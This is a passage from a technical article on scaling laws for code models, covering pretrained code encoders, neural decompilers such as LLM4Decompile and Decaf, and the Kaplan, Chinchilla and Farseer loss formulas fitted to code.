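But the models may also have needed more training. When Lin and Xie trained the 124-million-parameter model for longer on the same functions, its test loss was still falling after 600,000 updates, or about 80 passes through the data. The training task probably helps explain why so many passes didn't cause overfitting, since a gap-filling model usually has different tokens hidden from it on each pass. If the smallest model benefited from six times as many updates, the larger ones may have needed more too. Lin and Xie never varied two of the three quantities together, and they leave the interaction to future work.

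Lin and Xie's models at first got worse beyond 757 million parameters, because of the order of operations inside each layer and not because of the data. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, and layer normalisation rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range. The original design rescales after the addition. Lin and Xie switched to Pre-LN, which instead rescales the input of each part of the layer and leaves a direct path through the whole stack of layers. The loss then fell with size again. A drop in performance at a larger size can therefore come from a fault in the training set-up. One sign of this is that the training loss gets worse too, since an overfitted model does well on its training data.

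Lin and Xie then fine-tuned the models on two practical tasks. In code search, the model finds the function that matches an English query, and it scores 100 if the right function always comes first in the list and 50 if it always comes second. In clone detection, the model finds programs that do the same thing, here among students' solutions to programming exercises. Scores on both tasks rose with more data, more parameters and longer training. The scores did not closely follow the power law of the loss, and the clone-detection scores had a turning point that Lin and Xie compare to the sudden appearance of new abilities in large language models.

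The last model, CoLSBERT, combines all of these increases. It has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 183 million sequences, or about 94 billion tokens, which is roughly 60 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Code search, average of six languages | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 70.2 | 83.79 |
| UniXcoder | 74.4 | 89.56 |
| CoLSBERT | 77.0 | 92.91 |

The two older models have about 100 million parameters and were trained on CodeSearchNet. UniXcoder's training also included several specialised tasks, some based on the code's syntax tree, while CoLSBERT was trained only on gap-filling. Scale therefore helped more than those extra tasks, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from more parameters and how much from more data.

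### Why pretraining weakens the rule

Elnaggar and colleagues repeated their 13 tasks with pretrained models. They first trained all three model sizes to fill gaps in the 38 million unlabelled samples, of which 31 million were English sentences and the rest code in nine languages. Then they fine-tuned a copy for each task. The table shows the five tasks on which the base model, when trained from scratch, had done worse than the small one.

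| Task | Small, from scratch | Base, from scratch | Small, pretrained | Base, pretrained | Large, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby documentation | 9.19 | 8.23 | 13.15 | 14.07 | 14.94 |
| SQL summaries | 17.55 | 15.00 | 17.71 | 17.66 | 18.40 |
| Commit messages | 39.61 | 38.67 | 44.22 | 44.17 | 44.41 |
| C# summaries | 19.74 | 18.65 | 20.40 | 21.12 | 21.43 |
| JavaScript documentation | 13.70 | 13.17 | 17.23 | 18.25 | 18.98 |

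After pretraining, the large model scored best on all five tasks. Moving from small to base no longer lowered any score by more than 0.05 points, and it raised the score on three tasks. Pretraining also helped most where data was scarce. It raised the base model's score by 5.8 points on Ruby documentation, with 25,000 examples, but by only 1.7 on API calls, with 7.5 million.

A model trained from scratch on 25,000 examples has to learn everything from them, including how English sentences are structured, what SQL keywords mean and how code relates to its description. A pretrained model has already learned English and code from a large corpus, so it only needs to learn the link between the two from the task's examples. That takes little training, so early stopping can end the run before the model memorises much.

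The length of the fine-tuning runs fits this account. On Python documentation, the small pretrained model reached its best score after 5,000 updates, the base model after 2,000 and the large one after 500, which is about half a pass through the data. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of training tokens is therefore much less informative for a pretrained model, because pretraining has largely set the parameters and the task data only adjusts them.

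A pretrained model has as much capacity to memorise as before, and would presumably still memorise a small dataset if trained on it for long enough. On program synthesis, scores fell slightly as the pretrained models got larger (90.30, 90.24 and 90.21), and Elnaggar and colleagues suspect overfitting. The gap between the best and worst scores is nine programs out of 9,967, so it may be due to chance. Pretraining also shifts training time to an earlier stage. The three sizes took 17, 53 and 82 days to pretrain, although the large model ran for only about half as many updates.

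In a more extreme case, *Novice Type Error Diagnosis with Natural Language Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses BERT, an encoder-only model pretrained on ordinary text, to find type errors in students' OCaml programs, such as an empty list where the function needs a zero. The model marks each token as part of the error or not. Accuracy is the number of tokens that both the model and the answer key mark as part of the error, divided by the number that either marks.

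Geng and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of BERT on two fixed sets of student programs from a university course, 2,712 from spring 2014 and 2,365 from autumn 2015. The programs had about 135 tokens each. They trained each model for 30 passes and averaged three runs. On the 2014 set, accuracy rose from 68.8% with 4 layers to 71.5% with 8, 74.1% with 12 and 77.6% with 16. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the largest model has about 200 million parameters, more than 500 for each token in the 2014 set. The small-set C decompiler had overfitted at 48 parameters per token.

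Geng and colleagues conclude that larger models gave higher accuracy instead of overfitting. Their tests across years only partly support this. In these tests, they trained on one year's programs and tested on the other's, where the students had worked on different problems. Accuracy still rose with every increase in size, but going from 12 to 16 layers added 1.4 to 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 points when training and test programs came from the same year. About half of the largest model's advantage seems to depend on familiarity with the exercises in the training data.

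Pretraining mattered more than size. The 12-layer model trained from scratch scored 60.7% on the 2014 set, well below even the pretrained 4-layer model's score, although the 4-layer model has only about 3 million parameters outside its embeddings by the same formula. Geng and colleagues did not train other sizes from scratch, so their results don't establish whether larger models would have overfitted without pretraining.

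Further pretraining on 20,000 student programs raised the 12-layer model's score slightly, from 74.1% to 74.7%, while pretraining on 350,000 OCaml programs from GitHub lowered it to 68.5%. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much professional code differs from beginners' code.

### Decompilers since 2022

Most newer decompilers start from pretrained code models. In *LLM4Decompile* (2024), Tan, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model, at 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. They measured re-executability, the share of decompiled functions that compile and pass the original's tests. Without fine-tuning, the 6.7-billion-parameter model recovered no functions from assembly, even though it had seen plenty of source code in pretraining.

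After fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model recovered 27.3% of the functions in a C version of HumanEval, and the 6.7-billion model recovered 45.4%. The gap was much narrower on ExeBench, a collection of real C functions from GitHub, where they recovered 14.5% and 18.0%. Both models had trained on 15 billion tokens, counting two passes and several compiled versions of each function. The researchers could fine-tune the 33-billion model on only 200 million tokens, but it still recovered 31.5% on HumanEval, more than the smallest model did with 75 times as much training. A larger model can therefore partly make up for less fine-tuning, though here the 33-billion model still did worse than the 6.7-billion one.

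In *Idioms*, Dramko and colleagues compared model size and training-data size more directly. They fine-tuned five pretrained models separately on 2,383,839 functions from ExeBench and on a random subset of 154,301. Their main measure, dependency-based equivalence, is the share of outputs that perform the same operations as the original function in a compatible order. They also counted how many outputs passed ExeBench's tests.

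| Pretrained model | Equivalent, 154,301 functions | Equivalent, 2.38 million | Passes tests, 154,301 functions | Passes tests, 2.38 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 30.62% | 32.09% | 44.43% |
| LLM4Decompile, 1.3 billion | 29.08% | 31.87% | 41.33% | 49.11% |
| CodeGemma, 2 billion | 29.00% | 30.89% | 41.29% | 48.32% |
| CodeGemma, 7 billion | 31.35% | 33.70% | 47.42% | 54.43% |
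| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 29.15% | 32.72% | 42.01% | 48.35% |

On the full set, the larger CodeGemma, which has 14 times as many parameters as CodeQwen, scored about 10% higher (33.70 against 30.62). Dramko and colleagues report that training on about 15 times as much data improved scores by 6 to 11%, but the gain calculated from the scores in the table is 18% for the smallest model and roughly 7 to 12% for the others. They think the gains are modest because the models had already learned C in pretraining.

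On the subset, the same 14-fold increase in size gave a 21% gain, twice the gain on the full set. For models trained from scratch, one would expect the opposite, since extra parameters usually help least when the training set is small. But a larger pretrained model brings more knowledge of C, which helps most when the fine-tuning data supplies little. For the same reason, extra data helped the smallest model most.

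The size of these gains depends on the measure. Counted by passed tests, the larger CodeGemma's lead over CodeQwen is 23% on the full set and 48% on the subset. Neither passed tests nor the dependency comparison is an exact measure. In *Faultless*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026) describe the dependency comparison as very brittle, because it rejects correct code over small differences that don't affect what the program does. They also point out that benchmarks with tests lean towards simpler functions, since tests for complicated ones are hard to generate. Their replacement compares two functions by running them symbolically, with unknowns in place of actual inputs, and trying to prove that they return the same values and leave memory in the same state. It can fail to prove that equivalent functions match, but it tolerates more variation in how the code is written.

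The models in the *Idioms* comparison differ in developer and pretraining data as well as size. Dramko and colleagues trained all the parameters of the 0.5-billion-parameter model for eight passes over the data. For the others, they trained only small added matrices, which takes less compute, for one or two passes. The 1.3-billion-parameter LLM4Decompile, which had already been trained on decompiled code, passed slightly more tests on the full set than CodeLlama, which is five times its size.

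Model size brought a clearer benefit when the researchers added the code of neighbouring functions to the input. This code helps a model work out the layout of data structures that one function uses only in part. On a harder set of functions with realistic data structures, the larger CodeGemma recovered 15.1% of the layouts with the neighbouring code and 9.2% without it, an improvement of 63%, while CodeQwen improved by only 5%.

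More fine-tuning data helps a pretrained decompiler mainly when it contains something new. For *Decompile-Bench*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected 100 million pairs of compiled and source functions from GitHub projects and kept the best 2 million. They then fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter LLM4Decompile model further on about 200,000 pairs from three sources and measured re-executability on their own version of HumanEval.

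- With no further fine-tuning, the model scored 16.2%.
- With pairs from ExeBench, on which it had already trained, it scored 16.8%.
- With unfiltered pairs from the new collection, it scored 15.9%.
- With filtered pairs from the new collection, it scored 20.9%.

A gain of 4.7 points from so little data is large beside the gains in *Idioms*, and the model did not grow at all. (The 16.2% can't be set against the 27.3% of the year before, because the two teams' test sets differ, and the later one includes C++.)

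The newest comparison of model sizes is in *Decaf*, where Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) fine-tuned LLM4Decompile models of 1.3, 6.7 and 22 billion parameters on the same ExeBench functions. The models rewrite the output of Ghidra, a conventional decompiler, as readable source code. The table gives the share of real functions that the models decompiled correctly, judged by tests. Stripped programs have had their function names removed, as released software usually has. The compiler setting -O2 rearranges code to make it faster.

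| Test programs | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 22 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised, stripped | 47.6% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
| -O2, stripped | 37.8% | 35.8% | 59.1% |
| Unoptimised, names kept | 43.0% | 51.8% | 61.3% |
| -O2, names kept | 38.0% | 44.4% | 53.8% |

The largest model did best in every comparison, though the fine-tuning data held at most 1.15 billion tokens. That is about 0.05 tokens per parameter, not far above the 0.02 at which the small-set C decompiler overfitted. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters made the results slightly worse on stripped -O2 code, although a two-point difference on a test set of at most 1,000 functions could be chance. Going from 6.7 to 22 billion, a proportionally smaller increase, brought larger gains in all four rows, the opposite of what diminishing returns would produce. The 22-billion model started from a later version of LLM4Decompile than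 the other two, which may account for some of its lead.

A small model with suitable training can also beat a much larger one without it. On stripped -O2 code, the original 22-billion-parameter LLM4Decompile got 24.0% right, against 37.8% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Shypula and colleagues fine-tuned. Their training data included stripped programs and the declarations that code needs to compile. The original model often used data types it never declared, and only 43% of its output compiled, compared with 87% for the small model. When the test programs kept their function names, the two models did about equally well.

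Shypula and colleagues argue for improving decompilers through search and relying less on additional data and training. Their system generates 32 answers with the model and discards those that don't compile. A second model, with 32 billion parameters, then compares each compiled answer with the original program and picks the closest match. On stripped -O2 code, this raised the 22-billion model from 59.1% to 83.9%. It raised the original LLM4Decompile from 24.0% to 73.5%, which is more than the better-trained model achieved with a single answer. The search needs no further training of the decompiler, but the second model took about two weeks to train on eight GPUs, and every function requires 32 attempts.

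## Formulas that relate loss to model size and data size

Lin and Xie varied data size, model size and training length one at a time, so a developer can't tell from their runs whether to spend additional computing on more training functions or more parameters. That takes a formula containing both model size (N) and data size (D). Researchers fitted the main formulas to English text and translation, and the constants change with the tokenizer, the text and the training set-up. The same algebra applies to code once someone has measured the constants there.

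### One formula for early-stopped loss

Kaplan and colleagues had a power law in N for plentiful data and a power law in D for very large models. They wanted a single formula that turns into the law in N as the data grows without limit, and into the law in D as the model does. They settled on

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}.$$

D again counts each token once, and L is the validation loss after early stopping. The exponents, fitted to English web text, are α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. The constants N_c (6.4 × 10¹³ parameters) and D_c (1.8 × 10¹³ tokens) only set the scale. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so its predicted loss approaches zero as N and D grow without limit. That can't be right for real text, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that their models' loss was nearing a lower limit.

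The data term inside the bracket has an exponent of one. Kaplan and colleagues expected overfitting to shrink in proportion to 1/D on large data sets, as sampling noise does, though they thought the theoretical case for this was weak. The better evidence is that the formula fitted their results on all but the smallest data set, which had about 20 million tokens.

The formula also yields an estimate of how much a limited data set costs. Kaplan and colleagues compare the early-stopped loss with the loss the same model would reach on unlimited data:

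$$\delta=\frac{L(N,D)}{L(N,\infty)}-1\approx\left(1+\left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}-1.$$

They call δ the extent of overfitting, though with early stopping it measures only the shortfall at the lowest point of the validation curve. It depends on N and D solely through N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to keep the same δ. Repeating a run with a different random start changed the loss by about 0.02. To keep overfitting below that level, they estimate that

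$$D \gtrsim 5000\,N^{0.74}.$$

This comes to about 4 billion tokens (42 per parameter) for a model with 100 million parameters, and about 23 billion tokens (23 per parameter) for a model with a billion parameters.

These constants are only a rough guide to a decompiler, which has a different design and a different kind of text. Even so, the formula reproduces the pattern in Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt's results. Going from 62 to 187 million parameters lowers the predicted loss by about 2% with the 319.5 million source tokens of the large C set, but by only 0.14% with the 16.7 million of the large OCaml set. (The OCaml set is about the size at which Kaplan and colleagues' fit had failed.)

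The formula's predicted loss always falls as N grows, if only slightly, because Kaplan and colleagues assumed that with early stopping and equally good training, a larger model would never do worse than a smaller one. In CodeTrans, the larger model did worse on five of the six smallest tasks, although its developers also stopped training early. Those scores measure text overlap, not loss, so they don't refute the formula, but they are a reason not to rely on the small gains it predicts for tiny data sets.

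### Translation models trained on limited pairs

Among tasks whose scaling has been measured well, machine translation is the most similar to decompilation. In *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021) trained encoder-decoder transformers with 393,000 to 56 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained the models from scratch on sentence pairs, with early stopping. For each language pair, they drew random subsets of the data, repeatedly halving the size down to about 0.1% of the full set.

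Kaplan and colleagues' formula fitted the results closely. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the exponents, show how much the loss falls when either model size or data size doubles and the other is plentiful.

| Into English from | Sentence pairs | α_N | α_D | Doubling parameters | Doubling data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.1 million | 0.11 | 0.38 | 7% | 23% |
| German | 28.3 million | 0.13 | 0.35 | 9% | 22% |
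| Chinese | 35.9 million | 0.12 | 0.43 | 8% | 26% |

For English web text, doubling the data lowers the loss by only about 7% in the same limit. Translation models trained on few pairs therefore gain far more from new pairs than the web-text constants would suggest. Gordon and colleagues do not explain the size of the exponents, but they found that a developer can estimate them with little compute. When they fitted the formula only to models trained on roughly 3 to 12% of the data, the exponents changed by at most 0.026.

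The power law broke down below about 5 megabytes of text, or 40,000 sentence pairs. As the data shrank further, the loss stayed near 7.8 nats, close to the 7 nats of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. About half of the 30,000 vocabulary entries never occurred in training, and reducing the vocabulary to 2,000 entries restored the power law. Gordon and colleagues advise against extrapolating from such runs or from subsets that contain less than half of the vocabulary. This warning also applies to small code experiments. The small OCaml set combined few tokens with large vocabularies, so its poor score may partly reflect rare entries that smaller vocabularies would have avoided.

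They also found that BLEU, a measure of translation quality, rose exponentially as the loss fell within one language pair and tokenizer, though the relation became noisy below a BLEU score of 15. For Tagalog and Swahili, with fewer than 50,000 sentence pairs each, they projected that spending $60,000 on new translations would roughly double either data set and add 10 to 15 BLEU points.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* reports different exponents for encoder size and decoder size, so total parameters alone can't accurately predict an encoder-decoder's loss. The effect of data size seems simpler. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) compares five layouts, from encoder-heavy to decoder-heavy, and finds that one law describes how the loss of all five changes with data size, once a single constant is adjusted for each model's capacity.

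### A size term plus a data term

Most later work starts from the formula in Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 decoder-only models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is known by the name of the large model they built to test it, Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

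E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss that even the best possible model with N parameters has, because a network of limited size can't represent every pattern. The data term, B/D^b, is the further loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of updates. D is the number of training tokens, each used once.

Because the formula adds separate terms for model size and data size, it implies that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a 100-million-parameter model as for a 10-billion-parameter one. Hoffmann and colleagues justify this with theory in which the rate at which training converges doesn't depend on the size of the network. The same theory suggests exponents of about one half, but the measured ones were lower (a = 0.34 and b = 0.28). The measured value of E was 1.69 nats.

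The formula's constants are less certain than its form. The published range for the exponent that sets the best model size is 0.454 to 0.455, which is unusually narrow for a fit to a few hundred runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which attempted a replication from a partial reconstruction of the original data, disputes the reported confidence intervals. The constants also transfer badly between projects. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that the published constants explained only 71% of the variation in another team's 29 single-pass runs on English web text. After the constants were refitted to those runs, the same formula explained 99%.

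### The gain from a doubling and the best split of a budget

Doubling N in the Chinchilla formula changes only the size term, so the loss falls by

$$\frac{A}{N^a}-\frac{A}{(2N)^a}=\left(1-2^{-a}\right)\frac{A}{N^a}.$$

In the same way, doubling D lowers the loss by

$$\left(1-2^{-b}\right)\frac{B}{D^b}.$$

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, doubling the parameters shrinks the size term by 21% and doubling the tokens shrinks the data term by 18%. Because these percentages are close, which doubling lowers the loss more depends mostly on which term is larger.

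The two gains are equal when the two expressions are equal. For small exponents, 1 − 2^(−a) is close to a × 0.69, and the 0.69 cancels from both sides, which leaves

$$\frac{a\,A}{N^a}=\frac{b\,B}{D^b}.$$

This comparison is nearly exact for doublings and exact for very small percentage changes. If the left side is larger, the model is size-limited, and if the right side is larger, it is data-limited. The two sides are equal when D is proportional to N^(a/b). When a is larger than b, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a larger model needs more tokens per parameter to stay in balance.

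A developer with a fixed computing budget can't double both. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, since a forward pass needs a multiplication and an addition for each parameter and the backward pass costs about twice as much. The budget is therefore C ≈ 6ND, and choosing N fixes D at C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives the loss as a function of N alone:

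$$L(N)=E+A\,N^{-a}+B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{b}.$$

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises, because each parameter added leaves computation for fewer tokens. The lowest loss is where the slope is zero:

$$-a\,A\,N^{-a-1}+b\,B\left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{b}N^{b-1}=0.$$

Multiplying by N and putting D back in place of C/(6N) gives a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b, the balance condition again. The reason is simple. On a fixed budget, 1% more parameters cost 1% of the tokens, so the split can't improve once the gain from the one equals the loss from the other. Solving for N and D gives

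$$N\propto C^{\,b/(a+b)},\qquad D\propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}.$$

If a and b are equal, parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gives exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D. They also estimated the exponents without the formula, by training models of many sizes at each of nine budgets and picking the size with the lowest loss. This gave 0.49 and 0.51, and repeating it on GitHub code gave 0.53 and 0.47. For a model with a billion parameters, the methods' estimates of the best data size range from 20 to 27 billion tokens.

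### Rereading a fixed set or reading each token once

In Gordon and colleagues' formula, D is the size of a fixed set of text that the model trains on repeatedly until validation loss stops falling, as in Kaplan and colleagues' data-size runs. Hoffmann and colleagues gave their models new tokens throughout, so their D is the total number of tokens processed in training.

| | Fixed set, many passes | Each token once |
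|---|---|---|
| D measures | the amount of distinct text | distinct text and length of training |
| Computation | 6ND times the number of passes | 6ND |
| Training ends when | validation loss stops falling | the planned tokens run out |
| Training and validation loss | can separate | stay together |

As in PolyCoder's run, ordinary overfitting can't appear in a single pass over text without duplicates, so Hoffmann and colleagues could use smoothed training loss in place of validation loss. Doubling D in such a run also doubles the number of updates, so the data term combines the loss from a small sample with the loss from too little training. Repeated passes over a fixed dataset reduce only the second.

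A low number of tokens per parameter therefore goes with undertraining in one setting and memorisation in the other. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. It was undertrained, and training a smaller model for longer on the same compute budget gave better results. The small C decompiler had 0.02 source tokens per parameter and memorised its training set over many passes.

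The popular rule of about 20 tokens per parameter describes how to reach a given loss on fresh data with the least compute, and is not a threshold for overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues' overfitting estimate happens to give nearly the same number for a billion parameters. For 10 billion parameters, their estimate is about 13 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues' compute-optimal ratio is still about 20.

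Whether a data set is large enough to count as unlimited depends on the model. In *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model with ten parameters, which would learn no more from a trillion tokens than from a billion. They suggest training the model and comparing its training and validation loss curves. If the two stay together throughout, the data is effectively unlimited for that size of model, and formulas that assume plentiful data apply. Under that condition, they used models of at most 60 million parameters to predict the loss curve of a 33-billion-parameter model, including its loss on code.

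In both settings, loss falls along a power law with diminishing returns, and whichever of N and D is scarcer relative to the other limits the gain from increasing the other. The comparison of doublings also works in both, if the constants come from the same kind of experiment. The best split of a compute budget doesn't carry over, because C is no longer 6ND once a model trains on the same data more than once. A team with 2 million functions and no way to get more can use extra computation only for a larger model or more passes over the data.

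Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes over web text, then predicted each loss with a single-pass formula that treated repeated tokens as new. The real losses were higher than predicted. The gap was zero at one pass, grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats, and was larger for larger models and smaller data sets. Adding this gap to the Chinchilla formula as a penalty gives a loss curve that can turn upwards, which neither original formula allows.

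### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann gave different advice on data

Kaplan and colleagues based their advice on splitting a compute budget on another formula, which replaces D in their early-stopped formula with the number of training steps and assumes unlimited data. From it they concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, the model would then be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as many tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, both would grow about threefold.

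Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their advice differed from Kaplan and colleagues' because of the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over about 130 billion tokens, so a model evaluated much earlier had not yet had the small updates that end a normal run. This made short runs look worse than they needed to.

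Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that the schedule was a minor factor. They analysed over 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and then correcting it step by step. The table gives their results on one of two web-text collections, and the results on the other were similar.

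| Set-up | Exponent of C for the best N | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted in the computation | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer, which turns the model's final vector into a probability for each vocabulary entry, makes up about 10% of the computation in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Leaving it out made small models appear to need far less computation than they did. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best total length of training for small models. Batches of half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred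 updates on a limited budget.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) recovers Kaplan and colleagues' exponent from the Chinchilla formula. It uses the formula to generate artificial results for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and counts only parameters outside the embeddings. A power law fitted to these results has an exponent close to 0.73. Embeddings make up half of the model at about 10 million non-embedding parameters, and their share shrinks as models grow, so some of the apparent rapid growth in N comes from leaving them out.

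Neither explanation concerns overfitting, so the dispute matters little for estimating how many functions a small decompiler needs. But the pitfalls matter a great deal for measuring scaling laws on code, because many code experiments use models of 10 to 200 million parameters. At that size, the counting method, the warm-up and the batch size can change a fitted exponent more than the data does.

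### Formulas in which size and data interact

Newer sweeps contradict the assumption that models of every size gain equally from more data. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models on a mix of web text, mathematics and code. They compared the losses of pairs of equally large models, one trained on about 1.4 times as much data as the other. In the Chinchilla formula, E and the size term cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other, so the difference should depend only on D. The measured difference also depended on N.

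They therefore let the data term change with model size, in a law they call Farseer:

$$L(N,D)=U(N)+\frac{B(N)}{D^{\,b(N)}}.$$

U, B and b each have the form exp(p·N^q + r), with their own p, q and r, so the law has nine constants, compared with five in Chinchilla's. The fitted data exponent b(N) falls from about 0.46 at 100 million parameters to 0.31 at 1 billion and 0.19 at 10 billion. More data still helps larger models more in absolute terms, because their data term is larger. Doubling the data from 10 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.014 bits per character for the 100-million-parameter model and by 0.021 for the 10-billion-parameter model. The best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with the budget. U(N) shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the law has no positive irreducible loss.

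On models beyond the fitted range, including one of 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for Chinchilla. This advantage seems to depend on the fitting method. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted both laws to 302 of the same runs with the same standard procedure. On the largest runs outside the fitted range, Farseer's error was 2.43% and Chinchilla's was 2.46%. For larger data sets alone, Farseer did worse, with an error of 4.13% against 1.98%. Li and colleagues had fitted Farseer in stages, which suggests that its nine constants are hard to estimate together.

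Videau and colleagues add a single constant, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D)=\left(\frac{A}{N^a}+\frac{B}{D^b}\right)^{k}+E.$$

This law becomes the Chinchilla formula when k = 1, and Kaplan and colleagues' early-stopped formula when b = 1 and E = 0. When k is below 1, extra parameters reduce the loss more if there is more data, and extra data reduces it more if the model is larger, which matches the measurements. On the same runs, this law's error was 0.47% for larger models and 0.88% for larger data sets, less than half of Chinchilla's.

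The condition for the best split doesn't change, because raising a sum to a positive power keeps the order of its values. The N and D that minimise A/N^a + B/D^b therefore also minimise the whole loss. The same applies to deciding which doubling is worth more. The fitted A, B, a and b do change, however, and at the largest budgets the best number of tokens per parameter differs between the two laws by a factor of 100.

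The choice of runs to fit matters about as much as the formula. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs that all had the same number of tokens per parameter. On runs with other ratios, Kaplan and colleagues' formula then explained 50% of the variation, and the Chinchilla formula explained 78%. Varying the ratio need not take much computation. Videau and colleagues trained their smallest models on many data sizes, and trained models of many sizes on only a small amount of data. With about a tenth of the computation, their law predicted the held-out runs about as well as the Chinchilla formula did when fitted to the full grid.

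## Scaling laws measured on source code

The Chinchilla and Farseer formulas apply to code only after their constants have been fitted to models trained on it. Luo and colleagues did this in a study published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, using 117 decoder-only models trained from scratch on source code alone. They conclude that code is "data-hungry", meaning that for a given amount of computation, the best code model is smaller than the best model of English and trains on far more tokens.

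### The models, the training code and the held-out code

The 117 models form a grid of nine sizes, from 201 million to 3.18 billion parameters, and 13 data budgets, from 2 to 128 billion tokens. Each size and budget is about 1.4 times the one before. The abstract gives 3.8 billion as the largest size, but the largest in the list of runs is 3.18 billion. D counts each token once, and no run repeated any code, because the training pool holds 895 billion tokens.

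The pool comes from the corpus that the OpenCoder project collected from public GitHub repositories up to November 2023 and then deduplicated. Luo and colleagues removed synthetic code and cut back the languages that were both very common and very repetitive, keeping 5% of the HTML and half of the Java. Python, JavaScript, PHP and Java each make up a little over 8% of the remaining tokens.

The pool was shuffled once and each run trained on the first part of it, so every smaller training set was contained in the larger ones. All the models were tested on the same held-out code. The 2022 decompilation experiment did neither, so its comparison of small and large training sets could not separate the effect of the amount of code from the effect of the kind of code.

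The models share one design, with proportions set by a fixed procedure, and range from 16 layers and a width of 1,024 to 40 layers and a width of 2,560. Each run had its own learning rate and batch size, calculated from N and D using published rules. This matters because Porian and colleagues had shown how much using a single warm-up and batch size for all models can distort a fitted exponent. The parameter counts exclude embeddings.

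Luo and colleagues' grid covers ratios from 0.6 to about 640 tokens per parameter, a range wide enough to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* proposes a test for this, based on how much the ratios in a sweep vary, and 13 of the 24 published sweeps it examined failed. Luo and colleagues' grid passes comfortably, though passing doesn't guarantee that the fitted constants are right.

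The held-out code, 6.3 million tokens from a company's internal codebase, is the weaker part of the design. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that they discarded files shorter than 128 tokens, copyright headers, and repositories with a lot of model-written code. They then checked the syntax with a language model and had three senior developers review what was left. Because the code was never public, the training pool is unlikely to contain copies, and Luo and colleagues also searched for exact and near duplicates. But the code comes from only one company, and about 0.7% of it is C++, compared with 7.5% of the training pool. Xuyang and colleagues built a second validation set from public repositories partly to make up for this narrowness, but the scaling study uses only the internal one.

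### Two formulas fitted to one grid

Loss fell with every increase in model size or training data when the other was held fixed. This was true even at the highest ratio of parameters to tokens, where a model with 3.18 billion parameters was trained on 2 billion tokens. Like PolyCoder, these models made at most one pass over their data, so they could gain little from memorising it.

Luo and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to these runs and found an irreducible loss E of 0.2193. The model-size term, A/N^a, has A = 534.374 and a = 0.4853. The data term, B/D^b, has B = 76.0743 and b = 0.2983.

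The Farseer fit is

$$L(N,D)=e^{-0.0047N^{0.239}-0.8188}+e^{62.8936N^{-0.0614}-14.0414}\,D^{-b(N)},\qquad b(N)=e^{-0.0209N^{0.1943}-0.1826}.$$

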